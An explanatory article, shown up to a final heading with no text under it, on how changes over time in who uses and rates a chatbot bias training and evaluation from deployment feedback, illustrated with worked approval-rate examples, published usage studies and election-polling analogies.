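# How changes in who uses and rates a model over time affect learning from deployment feedback

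## What learning from deployment feedback is, and what can change over time

Learning from deployment feedback means training or judging a released language model on the reactions of the people who use it. This feedback includes thumbs up and thumbs down, emoji, code edits that a programmer keeps, and follow-up messages asking for something shorter. The older and still common way to collect human judgements is to pay annotators to compare responses under written guidelines. A company that does this knows roughly who its annotators are and can hire similar people later, but it can't select its users in the same way. People who use a chatbot on a weekday in March may want quite different things from those who use it on a Saturday night in August, and the share of them who rate responses may differ too. A rise in approval may therefore mean that the model has improved or that different people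 are rating it.

Some live products already use models trained on deployment feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of Meta's assistant trained on users' heart emoji. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, can release a retrained version of its coding model about every five hours.

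### From a reaction to a new model version

Learning from deployment feedback starts when a user sends a message (the prompt), the model responds, and the system stores both, along with whatever the user does next. Some kinds of feedback are much more common than others. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a dataset of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Messages that refined or corrected an earlier attempt made up 26.5% of user messages, and praise made up 1.25%. Button presses can be even rarer. Han and colleagues found that users put a heart on about one model message in a thousand.

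A rater is a user whose reaction enters the log. Most users leave no rating most of the time, so the raters in a given period, called the feedback population, may differ quite a bit from that period's users. Both groups may also differ from the target population, which is the mix of people the developer wants the model to serve. Someone has to choose the target population, because no log contains it.

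Logged reactions cover only the responses that users actually saw. To score new ones, developers usually train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number predicting how people would rate that response. Some of its training data may be direct choices. Chat products sometimes show a user two responses side by side and ask which is better, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that companies may use the answers to train later models or only to compare existing ones. For choices between two responses, A and B, the usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

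$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A)=\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the two reward scores. Equal scores give B a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. In training, the penalty for each logged choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the response the user picked. A probability of 88% gives a penalty of 0.13, and a probability of 12% gives 2.13. The training algorithm adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as low as it can.

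*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from random utility, an idea from the study of consumer and travel choices. A person perceives each option's true score plus a random disturbance and chooses the option with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula results. Fitting one score per response to many people's pooled choices assumes that everybody shares that score, so all disagreement between them is treated as random disturbance. As a result, two groups with firm and opposite preferences can't be distinguished from a single group of undecided people.

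A thumb or a heart applies to a single response rather than a pair, so the reward model can be a classifier that predicts the probability that a response will get the reaction. Han and colleagues labelled each response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, so a response that a user liked but did not react to got the same label as one the user was indifferent to.

Next comes the update. The policy is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. (A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.) The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm moves probability towards the high scorers. Developers normally add a penalty for straying from the starting model. With the standard penalty,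 called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Zeng and colleagues give the best attainable policy in closed form:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The symbol x stands for the prompt, y for a response, and β for the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and B's score is half a point higher, which corresponds to 62% of raters preferring B. The new policy favours B by about 2.7 to 1 when β is 0.5, and by about 148 to 1 when β is 0.1. Real training runs may stop short of this optimum, but a modest majority among raters can still lead the model to almost always write the response they prefer. It therefore matters a good deal which response the majority prefers.

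Some loops have no separate reward model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a system whose reward comes directly from whether a programmer accepts or rejects a suggested edit. Its update rule is valid only for on-policy data, meaning data from the same model version that the developer is training. After one update, the logged suggestions belong to the previous version, so the developer has to deploy the new version to users to get fresh ones. Lambert points out that work on preference training often uses "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from roughly the current version of a model. Under either definition, fresh data come from a short period and depend on who used the model during it.

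Before release, the developer usually runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of the model over the same period and compares outcomes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta typically gives each version a tenth of the traffic for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and measures the results over a week. Random assignment gives both versions the same mix of users, apart from chance differences. If the new version does better, it replaces the old one, its conversations start to fill the log, and the loop repeats.

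### What goes into an approval rate

Suppose 70% of ratings were favourable last week and 74% are this week. To see what might have moved, divide the users into groups and write the observed approval rate at time t as

$$A(t)=\frac{\sum_g s_g(t)\,q_g(t)\,a_g(t)}{\sum_g s_g(t)\,q_g(t)}$$

For each group g, s is the group's share of use at that time, q is the probability that someone in the group leaves a rating, and a is the probability that the rating is favourable. This is an average of a in which each group's weight is s multiplied by q, so a small group that rates often can outweigh a large group that rarely does.

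A change in s is a composition shift, in which different kinds of people are using the model. A change in q is a response-rate shift, in which different users leave feedback. The remaining term, a, is harder to interpret because it can change for several reasons. The same people may come to like different things, which is preference change in the strict sense. They may also ask for different things, or a new model version may be answering them.

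The same person can belong to two groups in a day, depending on what they request. A lawyer might have the model check a contract at noon and invent a bedtime story at eight, with no change in her tastes. Jin and colleagues found WildChat users who preferred step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick takeaways in everyday advice. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed markedly between kinds of request, including romantic role-play and image generation. A shift in the mix of requests would therefore change the average by itself. In principle, one can account for this by defining groups by person and request together and computing the formula separately for each model version, but in practice the groups soon become very small.

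For a signal such as the heart, where no response counts as zero, the rate per message is just the numerator of the formula for the approval rate among raters. If every group became twice as likely to tap a button, the approval rate among raters would stay the same, but hearts per message would double.

### A worked example: noon and evening

Take two responses to the same prompt. Response A is terse and response B is warm. Work users prefer B to A in 40% of comparisons, and leisure users prefer it in 70%. Both groups are equally likely to record a choice, so q drops out of the formula. At noon, 80% of users are at work and 20% at leisure, and B wins

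0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%

of comparisons. In the evening the mix is 30% work and 70% leisure, and B wins

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 70% = 61%.

Although nobody changed their mind, a reward model fitted to the noon choices would score A above B, and one fitted to the evening choices would score B above A.

The percentages are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but users do seem to have stable differences in taste like these. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversation histories. It classified 36% as preferring concise responses and 50% as preferring expansive ones, with no clear preference for the rest. Because a model inferred these preferences, the exact shares are less reliable than the finding that users differ.

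A developer who sees only the jump from 46% to 61% cannot tell what caused it, because each change in the table below produces the same result from the noon situation. Leisure users prefer B in 70% of comparisons throughout.

| Change since noon | Leisure share of users | Leisure users' readiness to rate, relative to work users' | Work users' preference for B | Observed win rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
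| None | 20% | equal | 40% | 46% |
| Composition shift | 70% | equal | 40% | 61% |
| Response-rate shift | 20% | about 9 times as high | 40% | 61% |
| Preference change | 20% | equal | 59% | 61% |

These cases call for different actions. If work users now prefer the warm response, the developer has a reason to give it to them. If leisure users have only started to rate nine times as often, the users and their preferences haven't changed, and retraining on the raw choices would make the model worse for most of them. A composition shift is harder to handle, because the evening users are real and their preferences matter, but how much they matter depends on the target population. A developer who wants to serve work and leisure users equally should use a win rate of 55%, which is not the win rate in either the noon or the evening log.

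### Drift that returns, drift that stays, and drift the model causes

The noon-to-evening swing is cyclic drift, which repeats on a schedule. The changes between weekdays and weekends, or between term time and summer, may also produce cyclic drift. Lasting drift does not reverse. The standard example is a product that enthusiasts use first and everyone else adopts later.

Recurring swings can average out over time, but lasting drift does not. If the developer collects equal numbers of comparisons at noon and in the evening, B wins 53.5% of the pooled set, and the next day's pool should come out about the same. That figure is still an average over whoever turned up and rated, which is not necessarily the target population. With lasting drift, old comparisons describe a set of users who are no longer there, so collecting more of them only makes the wrong answer more precise. The two kinds of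 change can be hard to tell apart while they are happening. Three weeks of data from June may show students leaving, but not whether they will come back in September.

Much of this drift has outside causes, such as a public holiday, a school calendar or a competitor's launch, but the model causes some of it. Suppose the developer in the example goes by the evening comparisons and releases a warmer model. Some work users find it tiresome and leave, so their share of noon comparisons falls from 80% to 60%, and B's win rate at noon rises from 46% to 52%. The rate rose because the people most likely to object left, so the developer would be wrong to take it as proof that the warmer style was right.

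The evidence for drift of this second kind is mostly indirect. When Meta added image generation to its AI characters, Nie and colleagues measured a 1.7% rise in engagement breadth, the average share of days in a one-week test on which each user was active. A product change can therefore alter how often people are active, but this measure doesn't show whether the extra activity came from the same kinds of people. Rating habits may change too. Jin and colleagues expect users to give more written feedback once they know that models learn from it. Jackson and colleagues, writing about Cursor's Composer, instead expect feedback to become less frequent as the model takes on longer tasks and its users check in only every few hours.

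An A/B test can help separate changes in the user population caused by outside events from those caused by the model itself. A holiday affects both groups in the test alike. If the new version drives people away, only its group loses those users, and the developer can see the difference, provided the test runs long enough for them to leave.

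## How the use of AI assistants varies by hour, weekday, season and year

AI companies publish much more about what people ask their assistants than about who rates the answers. Their usage studies provide evidence about each group's share of use and the mix of requests, but not about whether the people studied ever rate answers.

### Through the day and the week

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study designed around timing, analysed 37.5 million conversations with the company's AI assistant, Copilot, from 7 January to 25 September 2025. The researchers sampled about 144,000 conversations at random each day, excluding commercial and educational enterprise accounts. Automated classifiers assigned each conversation a topic and, separately, an intent, such as searching for information or asking for advice.

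On desktop computers, "Work and Career" overtook "Technology" as the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. On phones, "Health and Fitness" ranked first at every hour, while entertainment dropped during business hours and recovered in the evening. Religion and philosophy rose in the ranking late at night and stayed higher until dawn. In August, programming consistently ranked above games on weekdays and below them at weekends.

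Costa-Gomes and colleagues give each topic's rank but not its share, so readers can't tell how much that share changed. A topic can pass the one above it by gaining a tenth of a percentage point, or lose half its share and keep its rank. The sample was also about the same size every day, so it can't be used to tell whether people used Copilot more on Monday than on Sunday.

What people ask about a topic can also change while the topic's rank stays the same. *Health Check* (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah) studied more than half a million Copilot conversations about health from January 2026. Emotional wellbeing accounted for 3.4% of them in the morning and daytime, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night. It was also 75% more common on phones than on desktops. Even if health is the top topic on phones at both noon and midnight, the best tone for a reply could well differ between the two.

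The best figures on the size of the weekly swing come from the June report of the Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, across the chat product and Cowork, a related product for longer tasks. At weekends, a smaller share of conversations involved business correspondence and slide decks, and a larger share involved emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. The change was largest in high-income countries.

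These shares can replace the invented ones in the noon-and-evening example. If personal users replace leisure users, the preferences stay the same, and raters resemble users, the warm response would win 50.5% of comparisons on a weekday and about 55% at a weekend. That rise of about 4.5 points is less than a third of the jump in the invented example.

The people using an assistant may change over the week, as well as their requests. Anthropic found that at night and at weekends, a larger share of work conversations involved tasks from better-paid occupations, and a smaller share involved tasks from jobs in the lower half of the wage range, such as clerical work and telemarketing. Anthropic couldn't identify anyone's job, but the pattern is what one would expect if programmers and marketing managers were more likely than clerks to work on Saturdays.

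Some specific requests vary widely in frequency within a day. Anthropic found that recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and that requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. Broader subjects vary less. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that an opt-in panel of Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Work questions peaked mid-morning, at about one conversation in nine. Health questions reached about one in eight at 5 and 6 a.m., against one in ten overall. Their share can rise before dawn without an increase in their number, because most other people are asleep. Those hours may contribute little to feedback pooled over a week, but they could supply most of a batch collected over a few hours.

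### Term time, holidays and single days

Schoolwork has the clearest seasonal pattern. According to OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026), Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million a week in summer. These messages also rise on Sunday evenings. In the Rutgers panel, questions about schoolwork rose in late August, dipped at Thanksgiving, fell by half over the winter break and declined again in summer. The panel includes only adults, so its figures mostly reflect college students and perhaps some parents and teachers. In the Copilot data, science and language learning fell in the rankings in summer, while entertainment rose.

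A drop in schoolwork requests could mean that students stopped using the assistant or that they kept using it for other things. Weekly totals by subject are consistent with either explanation. The difference matters for feedback because if students keep using the assistant through July, the ratings still reflect their preferences.

Some press reports describe larger swings. Futurism reported that ChatGPT use fell from an average of 79.6 billion tokens a day in May 2025 to 36.7 billion in June, and TechRadar reported a rebound to 78.3 billion on 18 September. Both took their figures from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Its traffic doesn't include students using the ChatGPT app, and it could change a great deal if a single large application switched models. OpenAI's own classwork counts are much better evidence for a school-year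 cycle.

Even with good data, a seasonal change can be hard to separate from a lasting one. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) compared Claude.ai conversations from February 2026 with a sample from the previous November. Coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use had risen from 35% to 42%, leaving roughly 46% for work both times. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter breaks in some countries, and also notes that sign-ups began to increase around February and brought in more casual users.

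If coursework had shrunk and the ratio of personal to work use had stayed the same, personal use would have risen only to about 38%. The students' absence could therefore explain about three of the seven points, because it leaves a larger share to everyone else. The other four must have another cause, which may not reverse when the students return in March.

Use can also change around particular dates. On Copilot, conversations about personal growth rose in the days before Valentine's Day, and those about relationships spiked on the day itself. On Claude, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th, the US filing deadline, and dropped sharply on the 16th. A week of feedback ending on the 15th would therefore contain far more tax questions than the following week.

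### Launches, prices and new products

Companies also change the mix of requests when they release new features. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified about 1.1 million messages sent on OpenAI's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Requests involving images and other media grew from 2% to just over 7% of the total, with a large spike in April 2025 after ChatGPT gained new image-generation features. The spike faded, but the share stayed well above its earlier level.

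In Copilot's desktop rankings, creating art and design ranked third or fourth for two months of 2025, then dropped out of the top ten. On phones it stayed in the top ten and slipped only in September. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest a link with public excitement about image generation at the time. A developer who looked only at desktop users would have concluded that interest was brief.

Such a burst can also lower average satisfaction. Chatterji and colleagues used another classifier to judge from a user's next message whether the user seemed satisfied. Satisfied reactions outnumbered dissatisfied ones 1.7 to 1 for images and other media, compared with more than 7 to 1 for self-expression, which includes chitchat and personal reflection.

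Users can also move their requests from a chat product to newer products. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding agents and to tools that call OpenAI's models directly. Anthropic describes a similar move from Claude.ai to Claude Code, its coding agent. Programmers who switch may be using the same company's models more than before, but their reactions to code are no longer recorded in the chat product's log.

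There is less evidence on the effect of prices. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports from OpenAI's usage data that about three-quarters of requests on the Free plan in September 2026 had nothing to do with work. On Go, a paid plan that OpenAI promotes as low-cost, the share was 57.6%. This difference doesn't establish that a new free tier would bring in more personal use, because these users chose their plans under existing prices. The comparison can't show who would arrive if a plan became cheaper, or how many existing customers would switch to it.

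### From early adopters to everyone else

The longest trends come from ChatGPT. In the first few months after its release in November 2022, about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically masculine first names. By June 2025, that share had fallen to 48%, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Work messages more than tripled over the same year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew much faster.

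OpenAI has since rebuilt the series with larger samples. In the new version, which Rijo describes, the non-work share was 48.4% in July 2024 and 67.8% in September 2026. Anyone who set the 73% from the old series beside the 67.8% from the new one would conclude that non-work use had fallen, when the two aren't comparable. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, gives more of the changes over those 27 months:

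| Share of consumer ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 48.4% | 67.8% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From adults aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From adults aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

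OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that the figures leave out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and so probably understate business and technical use. OpenAI also excludes people who have opted out of having their conversations used for training. This exclusion matters less here than it would in a study of the general public, because a developer who respects the opt-out wouldn't train on those conversations either.

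Most of the table's shift from work to non-work use took place within cohorts of accounts grouped by sign-up date, rather than through newcomers replacing early adopters. Chatterji and colleagues found that among people who had joined by the middle of 2024, the share of non-work messages rose almost in step with the share among all users. If newcomers had caused the rise, the share among these oldest accounts should have stayed roughly flat. Later cohorts did send a somewhat higher proportion of non-work messages, which accounts for a smaller part of the change.

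This is good evidence against new sign-ups as the main cause, but weaker evidence that individuals changed their habits, because a cohort's non-work share also depends on which members send the most messages. If the lawyers who joined in 2023 now send fewer messages and the hobbyists who joined that year send more, the share rises even though each person asks for the same things as before.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many distinct kinds of task. The second figure counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can't go down, and the doubling is less impressive than it looks. Because long-standing users send more messages, they make up a larger share of the log than of the user base.

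The Copilot study can't distinguish the effect of new users from changes in existing users' habits, because its sample doesn't follow individuals. Between January and September 2025, programming fell in rank and "Society, Culture, and History" rose. Costa-Gomes and colleagues think that existing users broadened their habits while less technical people joined. They also report that vague openers such as "Hi Copilot" were common early in the year and became much rarer. Users may have learned what Copilot is for, or newcomers may have already learned this from another chatbot.

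Anthropic's March report compares Claude users by how long they have had an account. Personal matters made up 38% of conversations for users who had joined a year earlier and 44% for the newest users. Given this six-point gap, newcomers would have had to replace about two-thirds of the year-old accounts to raise the overall share by the four points that the missing students don't explain. Some existing users had probably also changed what they asked for.

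Users who had been on Claude for at least six months also had a conversation success rate about five percentage points higher than newer users, or four points higher after Anthropic controlled for task, model, country and kind of use. Anthropic used Claude to judge which conversations succeeded. If user ratings follow the same pattern, a wave of new users would lower the approval rate of an unchanged model. Anthropic says the cause is uncertain, because long-standing users may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have left and so be missing from the sample.

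These trends may not hold everywhere. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its main title with the OpenAI paper, found that the split between work and other use had been very stable since mid-2024 in each country except Brazil.

### When the schedules overlap

Anthropic and Rutgers report hours in local time, which makes daily patterns easy to see, but a global server log mixes time zones. At 2 p.m. Greenwich time, it is mid-morning in New York, 7:30 p.m. in Delhi and 11 p.m. in Tokyo, so one hour of the log can combine office work, family time and late-night questions.

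That combination changes as the product spreads. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, personal conversations made up 63.7% of the total in Brazil and 55.0% in Nigeria, so the overall mix of uses depends partly on which countries are growing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person. Japan rose from 43rd to 35th in one quarter, and Brazil from 47th to 42nd. These ranks don't measure volume, but if usage grows faster in Japan than elsewhere, messages sent at night in Japan will gradually make up a larger share of the traffic in the same server hour.

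Both the users of AI assistants and their requests change by the hour, with the working week and the school year, and over the years as a product spreads. Personal use of Claude rises by almost 15 percentage points between a weekday and a weekend, while the non-work share of ChatGPT requests took 27 months to rise by 19 points. The comparison is rough because the products and definitions differ, but it suggests that logs from a Friday and a Saturday can differ nearly as much as logs recorded two years apart.

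## Who leaves ratings, and how rating habits shift

A chatbot's weekday and weekend users can differ a lot without changing its feedback, as long as the same kinds of people leave ratings. Companies publish little about who uses the rating buttons, but researchers know more about the feedback users write in the chat, because two large collections of conversations are public.

### Feedback in users' own words

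In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in two collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and rank the answers. WildChat users mostly had everyday tasks to do, while Arena visitors came to test models.

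The researchers read just over a hundred conversations and labelled every user message after the first. They counted a message as negative feedback if it rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake, or asked for something the response had left out. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages (58%) contained feedback, compared with 30 of 34 (88%) in WildChat. From the fifth message onwards, nearly every message in both collections contained feedback, though praise was rare throughout.

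About half of the WildChat feedback came in the fifth message or later, so people who persist with a problem supply much of it. Someone who closes the window after reading a poor answer leaves no written feedback.

*WildReward* (2026) reports much less feedback in WildChat. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions, since a user who rephrases a request hasn't explicitly complained. The sample of 34 conversations is also very small. Jin and colleagues likewise found little praise, in only about one WildChat message in eighty. But a developer who changed the definition of feedback halfway through a year could see its volume multiply even if the users hadn't changed.

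The feedback recorded also depends on how it is detected. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback in conversations they had labelled by hand. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct. A log built this way leaves out users whose complaints the classifier misses. If new users complain in a different style or language, the amount of recorded feedback could change even if they complain just as often.

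Praise doesn't always mean that a response was good. The researchers scored 6,000 user messages for toxicity and found that those leading to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. In the examples they read, some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were also the worst written, and many were attempts to get around the model's safety training. In WildChat, they were the best written, perhaps because users were pleased to get a good answer to a difficult and specific request. If users like those in LMSYS became a larger share of a product's users, praise would become a less reliable sign of quality.

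Complaints can mislead in the same way. *WildReward* notes cases in which users objected after a model correctly refused a sensitive request. These cases are probably a small share of complaints, since Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

### When one group rates more often than another

The noon example assumed that work and leisure users were equally likely to record a choice, and the warm response B won 46% of comparisons. Now suppose that work users, who make up 80% of the noon total, record a choice in 1% of the comparisons they see and leisure users in 3%. For every 1,000 comparisons shown, work users record 8 choices and leisure users record 6. The raters are therefore 57% work users and 43% leisure users. With the same preferences as before, B wins

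0.57 × 40% + 0.43 × 70% = 53%.

B now looks better at noon, although most noon users prefer A. In the evening, when 70% of users are at leisure, the same rating habits make leisure users almost 88% of raters and raise B's win rate from 61% to 66%.

If the developer knows which ratings came from work users, it can correct for this difference. Knowing the group isn't enough, though, if people within it rate more or less often depending on what they think of the response. Suppose work users who prefer the warm response record their choice 1.5% of the time, and those who prefer the terse one do so 0.75% of the time. The warm response would then win 57% of the work users' recorded choices, although only 40% of these users prefer it.

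This second kind of selection is likely with thumbs and hearts, because people press them when they feel something about a response. Mildly satisfied users have little reason to press either.

### A year of thumbs on Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public record of chatbot ratings over time. It covers more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had marked with a thumb up or down. Thumbs-up made up 72.8% of ratings in December 2024, 81.7% in April 2025 and 83.7% in October. Each full month's sample contains about 43,000 ratings, so chance can't explain the 11-point rise. Because the researchers fixed the sample sizes, these figures can't show whether users rated more or less often.

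Approval may have risen simply because Claude improved, but an improvement can also change who leaves ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that software development made up a shrinking share of the rated interactions, and they suggest that more capable models may have given programmers fewer failures to complain about. Suppose 730 of 1,000 ratings are favourable. If a better model prevents half of the 270 complaints and the number of favourable ratings stays the same, approval rises from 73% to 84% (730 of 865), which is about the size of the actual rise. If most of the missing complaints were about code, programming would also make up a smaller share of the remaining ratings, even if people used the model for programming as much as before.

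The study focused mainly on conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. These became more common among the rated interactions, as did signs that the user was vulnerable. A change in the mix of topics can't fully explain this, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics, such as mental health and relationships. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or vulnerable people may have become a larger share of raters. The researchers couldn't tell which, but they think it unlikely that people's lives had simply become harder.

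They also found that users gave these potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The growth in such conversations is therefore worrying for a developer that trains on these ratings, but it can't explain much of the rise in approval. Fewer than 10% of rated interactions had this potential for harm throughout the period. Even if users had given all of them a thumbs-up, their growth would have added less than three points to the approval rate.

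Approval also fell from 83.5% in August to 81.2% in September, then recovered in October. A temporary fault in the model or a few weeks of different raters could have caused the dip, and we can't tell which from the monthly figures alone.

### Ratings by hour and weekday

No public study appears to report how a chatbot's ratings vary by hour or weekday. The closest measurement comes from GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types and is separate from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, measured how often American users accepted its suggestions over four weeks in early 2022:

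| Period (US Pacific time) | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| Weekdays, 7 a.m. to 4 p.m. | 21.2% |
| Weekday evenings, nights and early mornings | 23.0% |
| Weekends | 23.5% |

GitHub records every suggestion as accepted or not accepted, so these differences can't come from a change in who leaves feedback. Programmers might be more relaxed at weekends, or different people might be programming then. To find out, the researchers used each person's usual working pattern to predict how often that person would accept suggestions.

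Users' usual working days predicted acceptance much better than the day a suggestion appeared. The predicted acceptance rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for the users most inclined to work at weekends than for those most inclined to work on weekdays. Whether a suggestion appeared on a weekday changed the prediction by only 0.4 points. People also accepted fewer suggestions when they worked at times that were unusual for them, such as a weekday programmer working on a Saturday. This is good evidence that the weekend rise was mainly a composition shift, although weekend programmers may also have had easier projects.

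The result applies only partly to chatbots. Chatbot users do a wider range of tasks than programmers do in a code editor, which could make the swing in approval larger. They also choose whether to rate, so a chatbot's ratings could vary by the hour even if users' opinion of its answers stayed the same.

Daily ratings do exist for the spoken chatbots that universities built for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition. *Proto* (2021) describes its daily ratings as volatile, but its seven-day average stayed between 3.15 and 3.23 in an early phase of the competition and between 3.23 and 3.48 in the quarterfinals. The team was improving the chatbot throughout, which may explain the rise. It doesn't explain the daily jumps, which might be due to chance.

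*Sounding Board* (2018), which describes another of these chatbots, reports about 69,000 ratings in a month, with a standard deviation of 1.40 on a five-point scale. At about 2,200 ratings a day, chance would usually move the daily average by no more than 0.06 points either way, but at 100 a day it could move the average by a quarter of a point. Swings in the daily average are therefore weak evidence of a changing audience unless the number of ratings is known.

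Researchers have studied time of day more in crowd work, where people do small online tasks for pay. *A Study of daily sample composition on Amazon Mechanical Turk* found no statistically significant demographic differences between workers who answered surveys posted at different times. Fordsham, Litman and Robinson (2017), in *Time of Day Selection Bias on Online Platforms*, found that evening participants on the same marketplace differed from morning participants in anxiety, procrastination and hedonism, among other traits.

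These findings are compatible, because two groups can have the same ages and incomes and still differ in temperament. Differences in temperament don't always change people's answers either, so night-time workers can be less conscientious on average and still make the same choices in economic games. The crowd-work studies show that the time of day can change who takes part, but not that it will change which chatbot responses people prefer. Crowd workers also take part for the money, while most people who rate a chatbot were using it for something else.

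Film ratings offer some evidence against a weekly rhythm. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) looked for day-of-the-week effects in more than 100 million ratings from about half a million Netflix customers and found none. But a customer may watch a film on Saturday and rate it on Tuesday, whereas people usually react to a chatbot's response within minutes. Requests to a chatbot also change between work and leisure in a way that films don't.

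### When opinion seems to swing

Election polling offers a clear example of a change in who responded that looked like a change in opinion. After Barack Obama performed poorly in the first presidential debate of October 2012, his lead over Mitt Romney disappeared from many polls. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) compares two Pew Research Center surveys. Obama led by 51% to 42% in September, and the candidates were tied at 46% in the days after the debate.

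Pew had also asked people how they voted in 2008. The share who remembered voting for Obama fell from 47% to 42% between the two surveys, and the share who remembered voting for John McCain, his Republican opponent, rose from 32% to 37%. Nobody's vote in 2008 could have changed, but some people might have misremembered it after the debate, or fewer Democrats might have been answering. Pew had interviewed different people each time, so its surveys couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

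Gelman and colleagues offered a daily survey to subscribers of Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service, and the same people could answer repeatedly. Participants had stated their party and political views when they registered. The analysis covered 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the first 2012 US presidential debate, with about 7,500 responding on an average day. In the two weeks after the debate, Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to respond.

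The researchers first adjusted each day's results for age, sex, race, education and state. Obama's support still fell sharply, much as it had in the media polls. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and 2008 vote, most of the fall disappeared. (A later section explains the method, a form of post-stratification.) *Don't believe the bounce* (2016), an article about the same project, reports that fewer than 2% of respondents changed their preferred candidate in the last month of the campaign. Two-thirds of the apparent swings came from changes in which party's supporters responded.

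In terms of the approval-rate formula, this was mostly a shift in response rates. The electorate and most people's preferences had hardly changed, but bad news made one side less willing to answer. A chatbot release could have a similar effect. Users who dislike the new version might lose interest in giving feedback, which would make the release look better than it is, or they might start using the thumbs-down button to protest.

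A protest could have a large effect on ratings because so few users normally rate. Suppose that 100,000 people use a chatbot in a day and 1,000 of them each rate one response, with 75% of the ratings favourable. If an angry online discussion brings in 500 more users, about 0.5% of the total, and each gives one thumbs-down, approval falls to 50%.

The Xbox study also suggests that a developer would need more than demographic details to detect such a shift. Even among people of the same age, sex, race, education and state, more Republicans than before were responding. Party affiliation was useful because it was closely related to people's answers and the researchers had recorded it before the debate. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent might be a user's earlier ratings or long-standing preference for short answers. Most users have never rated anything, so this information would often be missing.

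Applying the two-thirds figure to chatbots would be a mistake. Many Americans have firm party loyalties and rarely switch sides because of one debate. People may change their minds about a chatbot's tone much more easily, so real changes in preference could account for a larger part of any swing in ratings.

### When the product changes how people rate

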